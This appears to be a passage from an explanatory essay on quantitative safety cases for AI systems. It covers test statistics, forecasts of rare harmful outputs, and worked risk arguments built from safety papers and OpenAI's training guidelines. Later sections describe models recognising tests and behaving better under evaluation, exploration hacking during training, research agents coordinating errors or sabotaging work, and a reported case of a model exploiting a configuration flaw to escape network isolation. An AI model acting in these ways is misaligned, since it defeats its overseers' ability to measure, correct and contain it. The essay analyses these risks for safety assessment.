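4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products.

Each estimate has a margin of error, and the method combines the estimates into an upper limit for the total. Unlike the simple count of 2,995 tests, this limit accounts for doubt about the operational profile. The method also lets the assessor separate kinds of error. For example, misreading a red traffic light as green is a safety failure, while misreading a green light as red mainly delays the car.

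In the paper's demonstration, each input is a point in a square, which is divided into 62,500 cells. A picture has thousands of pixels instead of two coordinates, so the number of cells becomes unmanageable, a problem noted in the paper. Cells with no labelled data are another weakness, because the method takes the classifier's most common answer there as the correct label. This assumes that the classifier does better than guessing, but one that is consistently wrong in such a cell would appear to be right.

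In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues use this estimate in a safety argument for a whole vehicle. They identify hazards and trace them back through a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could cause an accident, to set a limit on the classifier's probability of misclassification. They then compare the estimate with that limit. Their case studies include simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They suggest treating the risk as acceptable if the system is at least as safe as one without AI or as a human operator.

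### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations treat tests as independent. The 2020 framework repeats the view that dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, though it calls for more study. Two years later, Zhao, who had co-written the framework, and Salako found that the effect can be decisive.

They use a model by Jerome Klotz with one extra parameter, the chance c that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n successes in a row is:

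(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − c)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1)

If c equals p, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If c is 1, every test repeats the outcome of the first, as in the earlier example of a shared fault, so the chance of passing every test is 1 − p however many there are. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would pass a million such tests with probability 0.9999.

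Nobody expects real tests to be that dependent, so Salako and Zhao considered assessors who only slightly doubt that tests are independent. Three hypothetical assessors start 60% to 83% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁴. Each allows a 5% chance that failures cluster and a 5% chance that they are spread more evenly than they would be at random. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessors' worst-case confidence first rises, then falls towards zero. Only the doubt about clustering causes the fall.

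A small invented case explains this counterintuitive fall. An assessor is 95% sure that the tests are independent and p is 10⁻⁵. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that p is 0.001 and all the tests have the same outcome. The system with the lower p has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while the other has a 99.9% chance of passing any number. A long clean record is therefore evidence that the tests are not independent, and the assessor's confidence in the better system falls to 87% after 100,000 clean tests, 49% after 300,000 and less than 0.1% after a million.

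Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and judges that miss failures as possible reasons. A developer can check the judge by mixing known harmful answers into the test. Preliminary results also suggest that the problem shrinks if the assessor has some justified confidence that the software has no faults, since a faultless system would also pass any number of tests. Such confidence could help with a simple access rule, but not with a classifier that has already missed something.

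In AI tests, results are often dependent because many prompts are rewordings of the same attack. Suppose a developer generates 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 attacks 100 times each, and the safeguard blocks them all. If the prompts were independent, the developer could claim a p of at most 0.1%. If all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5%. The right limit is probably between the two, and to estimate it the developer needs evidence of how much results vary between versions of the same attack.

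### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A clean test records only that each answer was acceptable, not how likely the model was to give a bad one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour (θ(x) in the notation used earlier). It then uses these measurements to estimate the highest elicitation probability among many more queries than were tested.

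The tester converts each elicitation probability θ into a score, −log(−log θ). The tester then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 10,000 or one in 100,000 is expected to reach. The method relies on this linear relationship continuing further into the tail of the distribution.

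In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight line means that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, which is one bad answer in 60 tries. This forecast would come from a thousand queries that produced no bad answers.

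Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models, using 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling many answers. They compared the tail fit with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

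| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were that close. If this covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Underestimates are the worse mistake for a safety case, and the tail fit underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

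The fixed sentence is only a rough stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that marked useful instructions. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but sampling hundreds of answers to every query takes a lot of compute.

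Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they need to sample. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal, then sample answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

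Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives one half the time. A harmful answer is then 5,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, so each one counts as 1/5,000. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

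To check the method, Angell and colleagues first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries from five small open models. None of the queries used a jailbreak. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer was far higher than a single answer to each, chosen without randomness, would suggest:

| Model | Harmful in a single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
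| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling matched these direct estimates for most queries with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But some of its estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and 10,000 direct samples cannot confirm a probability far below 10⁻⁴. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. If the original model can cause harm in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will probably be too low, and the samples will not reveal the error.

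In the same paper, another model produced 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 queries, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A very small θ for one wording is therefore poor evidence about θ for other wordings of the same question.

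Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every query in the larger part had a reworded version of itself in the smaller one, which made this an easy test of prediction on unseen queries. Holding out all rewordings of some questions would have better imitated new use.

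Both methods assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study changes in that distribution or attackers who adapt to the model. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, and repeating the forecasts during deployment. Their queries came from a model instructed to seek dangerous information, so the results are probabilities per attack.

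### Confidence in a product

A safety case that multiplies a demand rate by a failure probability combines two uncertain numbers. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that at most 50,000 dangerous requests arrive in a year, and 95% confident that the failure probability p is at most 0.001. If both limits hold, the expected number of misses is at most 50 a year. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. The developer can therefore be at least 90% confident in the limit of 50 expected misses a year.

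Adding the doubts gives this limit whether or not they are independent, as in Littlewood and Povyakalo's method for two layers of protection. If they were independent, the confidence would be 0.95², or 90.25%, so assuming independence would gain almost nothing.

The total doubt grows with the number of uncertain factors. The earlier worked example had five. If the developer has 95% confidence in a limit for each, the combined limit is guaranteed only 75% confidence. To guarantee 95% overall, the developer needs 99% for each. For the classifier's p, this is easy to achieve, since it takes 4,603 clean tests instead of 2,995. No comparable test exists for the chance that a dangerous answer leads to serious harm. The developer can instead divide the doubt unevenly, for example by allowing 4% for the chance of harm and 0.25% for each of the other four factors.

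A joint limit at 90% confidence does not limit the expected number of misses, because the number could be far higher in the remaining 10% of cases. In the same way, 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001 allowed an expected p of 0.051. The developer has to either state the top claim with its confidence or find an upper limit on the number of misses in the worst case.

### Evidence after an update

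Developers change AI models often, and each change weakens the evidence from earlier versions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, which might make the system worse by any amount. The only way they saw to be confident in a repair was to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Zhao and Banks's framework and the Klotz model both assume a system that doesn't change.

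The strictest response is to restart the count with every version. For claims about failures per demand, this may be quick, since a developer can run another 2,995 tests in an afternoon. The tests need fresh prompts if the developer trained the new version on failures from the old ones, because the model may have learned to handle those prompts and little else.

Updates weaken claims about failures per year more than claims about failures per request. A company with 10,000 agents needs about 110 days to collect 3,000 failure-free agent-years, enough to claim a rate of at most 0.001 failures per agent per year. If it updates the agents every month, each version collects only about 830 agent-years, enough to claim a rate of at most 0.0036.

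Earlier versions can still support a prior belief about a new one. If ten releases in a row met a limit of 0.001, and the next one is a comparable trial, the formula for repeated successes gives 92% confidence that it will meet the limit too. From this, conservative Bayesian inference gives an expected p of at most 0.084 before any new tests. After 1,000 clean tests of the new version, that bound falls to about 0.00103, so most of the assurance comes from testing the new version. The developer also has to know that the earlier releases met the limit, and a short period of use without reported failures cannot establish that.

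## A combined safety argument, premise by premise

The company in the earlier worked example runs a chat assistant behind a classifier and uses an agent to maintain its servers. Imagine that it wants to claim an expected number of serious harms below 0.01 a year for the whole deployment. In this section, a request is a single message to the assistant, and a demand is a dangerous request that the classifier should block. The claim follows from seven premises, whose limits are invented:

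1. The company has listed every hazard that could lead to serious harm.
2. It counts each hazard once. It counts the classifier's failures per demand and the agent's per unit of time, and the agent causes at most 0.001 serious harms a year.
3. At most 60,000 dangerous requests arrive in a year.
4. The running classifier misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous requests that people really send.
5. The classifier goes down silently at most once a year on average, and a check every four hours finds every outage.
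6. At most 1 in 10,000 of the dangerous requests that get through leads to serious harm.
7. All this holds for 12 months or 4 billion requests, whichever comes first. After that the claim lapses.

By the formula from the worked example, these limits allow 0.0084 serious harms a year. That leaves a margin of 0.0016 for whatever the company has overlooked, and an objection to a premise matters if it could add that much to the total.

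### Listing and counting the hazards

No test can show that a list of hazards is complete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

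Published safety arguments often deal with this problem by claiming less. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) covers one class of harm and assumes that an assistant can contribute to it only by helping novices along one route. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) considers three ways an AI research agent could do harm, and would rely on expert threat modelling to show that there are no others. Narrower claims are easier to defend, but they leave out risks that the public still bears.

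The company could instead assign surprises their own rate. If two unlisted hazards come to light in use each year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm before the company contains it (invented figures), they add 0.002 serious harms a year. That exceeds the margin, so the top claim would fail even if every listed hazard met its limit. Earlier releases give some evidence of how often surprises occur, but the company would have to rely mostly on judgement to estimate the chance that one leads to harm.

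Premise 2 is harder to satisfy when safeguards are layered. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if something prevented it. In a combined argument, a prevented attempt is a demand on the safeguard that stopped it. If the agent tries to delete backups once a year and a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 attempts, the expected number of deletions is 0.001 a year. A company that logged only completed deletions would probably see none for centuries, and would not learn how heavily it relied on the monitor.

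Some failures will still fit under two headings. The company can then count them under both, since this only makes the total too high.

### Attackers who arrive together

A yearly limit on dangerous requests is hard to defend because attackers react to weaknesses. For example, if someone posts a jailbreak that beats the classifier half the time, dangerous requests might jump from 100 to 1,000 a day. The classifier would then miss 500 a day instead of one every ten days. If 1 in 10,000 missed requests leads to serious harm, each day would add 0.05 to the expected number of serious harms, which is five times the limit for the year.

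This probably overstates the danger, because most people who copy a jailbreak from a forum are curious and don't plan to hurt anyone. But even if each of the 900 extra requests is a hundred times less likely to lead to harm, a day still adds about 0.0055.

A better reply is that the company decides what its assistant answers. It can block the topic, suspend accounts or take the assistant offline. If it does so within six hours, the episode adds about 0.0014, which is just within the margin. Premise 3 then depends on the company's promise to react that quickly, and keeping the promise makes the assistant somewhat less helpful, because blocking a topic also blocks harmless questions about it.

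The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case makes a promise of this kind. It keeps a red team (testers who try to get past the safeguards) working after release. It pays people who report jailbreaks, buys others on black markets if a novice could afford them, and updates its models every 24 hours to resist them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit, though they call the month an arbitrary stand-in. The developer must also estimate how much risk would build up over that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

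In the jailbreak example, a month without a reaction would add about 0.16 serious harms. Reacting within a month may still be fast enough if an attacker needs long-term help. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice, so a few hours without a reaction would help such a person little. The right reaction time therefore depends on how many answers an attacker needs.

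### Models that recognise a test

Even a test that perfectly matches real requests can give misleading results if the model can detect that it is being tested. The model might refuse a dangerous request from an evaluator but answer the same request from a user. Clymer and colleagues therefore include a separate claim that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as it will in deployment.

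Let r be the share of test prompts that a model recognises as tests, and assume that it never fails on those. If p is the failure probability on unrecognised prompts, which is also the failure probability in real use, the test will on average measure:

(1 − r) · p

If r is 90%, the true p is ten times the measured value. A run of 2,995 clean tests, which would normally support a limit of 0.1%, then counts as only about 300 and supports a limit of 1%. If the model recognises every test, a clean record gives no evidence about its behaviour in use.

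A small classifier that only labels messages is less likely to behave strategically than the assistant or the agent. The seven premises do not rely on the assistant's own refusals, so the total cannot be too low because the assistant recognized that it was being tested. The agent's limit of 0.001 could be too low if the agent recognized its tests.

Developers can make recognition harder by replaying tasks from real use. They can also try to measure r. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends developers track whether models recognise tests and set blocking thresholds. This measurement can miss recognition that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes a similar point about cheating, noting that a model that writes its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than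 one that leaves it out. A developer who finds signs of recognition in 5% of the reasoning therefore knows only that r is probably at least 5%.

### Failures that nobody notices

OpenAI has published some of the time limits that premise 5 needs, though they concern misbehaving models rather than a broken classifier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news article, reports that OpenAI can halt a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Issuing the alert and deciding whether to pause could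 therefore take about an hour, while stopping the output adds less than a minute. In the worked example, about four dangerous requests arrive in an hour.

The clock starts only when the monitoring flags something. An outage of the monitor itself, or an unnoticed gap in a barrier, can last much longer. IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model in training used a configuration flaw to get past OpenAI's network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. For premise 5, the outage began when the flaw appeared, which may have been long before a model exploited it.

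One remedy is to search for such gaps deliberately. OpenAI has its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This can reveal a gap before a real incident does, although a later model may still get through a gap that these models miss.

Another is to stop the system when an expected response doesn't arrive. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on OpenAI's training guidelines, reports that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company in the worked example could similarly make the assistant stop whenever the classifier fails to block a regular test message. Monitoring also takes computing power. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors.

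### How much harm one failure can do

The evidence for premise 6 is the weakest, since no test can supply the figure and there are too few past cases to estimate a rate. The size of the harm also has no obvious upper limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which sets a minimum size but no maximum or probability.

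Counting serious harms also hides how much they differ in severity. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 serious harms killed 10,000 people and each of the others killed one. The average would be about 11 deaths per harm, with about ten of them due to the rare disaster. A company could meet its limit on the number of harms while nearly all the expected deaths came from a kind of event it had never seen.

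A safety case can address part of this by making a separate claim for each class of severity, as aviation regulators do. It can also limit the harm by design. For example, an agent without access to the backups can't delete them, whatever its failure rate. Where neither approach works, Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error has the worst outcome possible in its setting.

thezvi applies a similar distinction to AI training. He would accept some expected damage to outsiders if it were bounded well within the developer's ability to pay and the developer did pay. Unbounded damage, in his view, is potentially a very different matter. The top claim of 0.01 a year fits the first situation much better than the second.

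### When the argument expires

The date in premise 7 protects against changes in the world, and the cap on requests protects against growth in use. The cap of 4 billion allows for about 1.5 dangerous requests in 100,000, which is 50% more than the company expects. If use starts at 10 million requests a day and grows by 10% a month, the company reaches the cap late in the ninth month.

It cannot then renew the argument on the same terms. At that growth rate, the full year would bring about 6.5 billion requests, and if 1.5 in 100,000 were dangerous, the expected number of serious harms would be 0.013. Two safety cases that cover parts of the same year have to share one yearly limit.

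Evidence can also become obsolete on the second day if someone publishes an attack or finds a vulnerability in a server. A safety argument therefore needs to specify which events would end it early. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all related training runs immediately if a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the safety case.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to building a safety case around a "deployment window". They write that in safety engineering, the case accompanies a system from the start of development until its retirement. An expiry date is compatible with this if it only limits how long the developer may rely on old figures. It becomes a problem if the developer waits until the system is finished to start collecting evidence, because the design is then hard to change.

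### Debate and the share of wrong outputs

The debate-based sketch contains no yearly figure. It concerns an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debates between two AI systems. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one system breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other assigns each claim a probability. A model that imitates human judgement decides who wins. If the training succeeds, at most a share ε of the agent's outputs are wrong, so ε is an upper limit on the failure probability per output.

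The sketch adds a second number, Z, which is the fewest bad actions that could together cause unacceptable harm. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. A separately trained checker then debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. The developer also resets the datacentre after each run. If the agent can't take Z bad actions in one run, its errors won't add up to unacceptable harm.

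How much a threshold of Z bad actions reduces the risk depends on whether the errors are independent. If a run contains 1,000 actions and ε is 0.001, for example, a run contains one bad action on average. Even without independence, the chance of Z or more bad actions is at most 1/Z, because otherwise the average would exceed one.

| Bad actions needed for harm (Z) | Chance per run if errors are independent | Highest chance per run with any dependence |
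|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |

With two runs a day, the first row gives a chance of about 1 in 13,000 a year if errors are independent, but allows up to 73 harmful runs a year if they are not. Buhl and colleagues consider an agent that coordinates its errors, so the last column applies. They also warn that copies of the same system might coordinate across runs despite the resets, and the errors would then add up over the year.

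Behaviour can drift once the agent is at work, so the developer continues the debates and retrains the agent every k steps. This also keeps the agent's incentives in deployment the same as in training, which is the sketch's answer to models that behave well only under evaluation. Let ρ (rho) be the most that any single decision can cost compared with the best decision. Up to k decisions can pass before the training responds, so a new kind of mistake can cost about ρk before correction begins. If the training rewards exactly the right behaviour, the total loss over T decisions is of the order:

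ρk√T

"Of the order" means that the loss is at most some constant times this expression. When the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the loss grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls as the agent keeps learning. Halving k halves the bound. If the debates reward wrong answers in a share ε′ of cases, the loss has a second term, ρε′T, which retraining cannot reduce. With k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, and ignoring constants, the second term exceeds the first after about a million decisions.

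Both k and T count decisions, so turning the bound into a yearly risk requires the number of decisions per year as well as the constant.

The argument fails when one error is enough for disaster. Then ρ is as large as everything at stake, and even retraining after every decision can't prevent the first mistake. An agent could also behave well until a single decisive moment. In the invented example, with Z = 1 and 730 runs a year, ε would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to keep the expected number of harmful runs below 0.01 a year whatever the dependence. Buhl and colleagues accept that their sketch works only in "low-stakes contexts". They hope to extend it by checking candidate actions before the agent carries them out.

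The argument still has a gap even at low stakes. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For instance, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and do not yet know how to rule it out. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

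### From attackers' hours to yearly harm

Clymer and colleagues set a limit on expected harm and give deaths per year as one possible measure. They estimate this harm from the time that attackers spend. Each red team member works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many the assistant has answered after each hour of effort. The result covers a whole campaign of attempts, so the developer doesn't have to guess the success rate of a hundred attempts from the success rate of one.

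Account bans would interrupt this measurement, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. Another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer uses that time to set the penalty.

A model then uses the hours to estimate harm. Its inputs are how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time and how much time novices are willing to spend. In an invented example, 100 novices a year attempt an attack. Ninety give up after a month and ten after six months. With an unguarded assistant, a month of work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and six months a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the expected number of successes is 0.019 a year.

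Now suppose the safeguards delay each attacker by a month. The first group runs out of time before making any progress. Each attacker in the second group has five useful months left and, say, a 1 in 1,200 chance of success, which gives 0.0083 successes a year across the group. If novices would have succeeded 0.005 times a year without the assistant, the assistant adds 0.0033 successes a year. The safeguards work here mainly by delaying people until they give up, an effect that the share of blocked messages would not measure.

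This comes close to combining the two measures, since it connects answered requests with yearly harm and adds a monthly deadline for corrections. The safety case outline does not include downtime as a rate, only the claim that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective throughout the deployment. A developer would have to add an unavailability term, as in premise 5. The estimates of attackers' patience and chance of success depend heavily on expert surveys.

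### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment of the finished model.

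卜's summary of the guidelines, which is more detailed than that article, describes mostly procedure. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Neither the summary nor the article reports any failure rate or acceptable probability of harm in the guidelines.

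Some of the requirements could be given per-request or per-time numbers. The guidelines ask for monitoring with high recall, meaning that it should catch a large share of misaligned actions. The share it misses is a failure probability per demand, while the deadlines for acknowledging alerts are times. To calculate a yearly risk from these numbers, a developer would also need to know how often models attempt dangerous actions and how much harm an uncaught attempt does.

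By November 2026 OpenAI had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes. thezvi said the September text would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but doubted that the whole list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that it proceeds by enumeration, which is the weakness of premise 1.

| Argument | Main quantity | Where time comes in |
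|---|---|---|
| The 2024 sketch for frontier AI described at the start | Probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths | The limit is 10⁻⁷ per year |
| Clymer and colleagues | Expected harm that an assistant adds through misuse | Harm per year; attackers' hours; a month to correct the deployment |
| Buhl and colleagues | Share of wrong outputs, and bad actions needed for harm | Length of a run; retraining every k steps |
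| OpenAI's training guidelines | Reviews, vetoes and thresholds, with no reported rate of harm | Deadlines for answering alerts |

### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of numerical limits want evaluations to lead to decisions. Clymer and colleagues propose converting the risk levels in a company's safety policy, such as "high", into numerical thresholds. They grant that a calculation adds little when safeguards are obviously strong or weak, but say it helps when experts cannot easily judge whether the effort of evading the safeguards will deter attackers.

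Critics object that the inputs are guesses, which is especially true of premise 6. The calculation at least makes the guess visible, while a developer who writes only that serious harm is unlikely makes the same guess without stating it.

Another objection is that meeting a very low limit requires great confidence in the safety argument itself. If an assessor sees a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and thinks the risk would then be 1 in 1,000 a year, this doubt alone adds 10⁻⁵ a year to the estimated risk. That is a hundred times the 2024 sketch's limit of 10⁻⁷. Further tests of the system would barely change this figure, because the doubt is about the argument. The same doubt would hardly matter for a limit of 0.01 a year, so the objection is strongest when high stakes call for very low limits.

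A developer can avoid estimating risk by setting limits on capability instead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, describes such a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards when their models were about to cross a set threshold. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, along with other evaluations.

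Perplexity is easier to measure than the chance of a disaster. However, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A capability threshold can determine when a developer must make a safety argument, but the main question is still whether the developer can show that the safeguards are good enough.

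Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases from the perspective of traditional safety engineering. They argue that in much of the literature on these cases, a system counts as safe because its developer could not find problems at release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduced the chance of harm in decisions throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at the blades are one step among many. The paper also discusses Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues think the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Engineers call a document that merely confirms a decision "paper safety".

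British safety law requires employers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, even if they already meet a numerical limit. In practice, this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The company in the worked example expects 0.0055 serious harms a year, well below its limit of 0.01. It would still have to send the classifier a test message every minute instead of every four hours, because the change costs almost nothing and lowers the total to 0.0047. It would probably not have to employ people to read all 10 million daily requests.

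Judging what is disproportionate also requires numbers, but they can be rougher. To justify the more frequent checks, the company only needs to know that they would prevent nearly all of the 8.3 unguarded requests a year.
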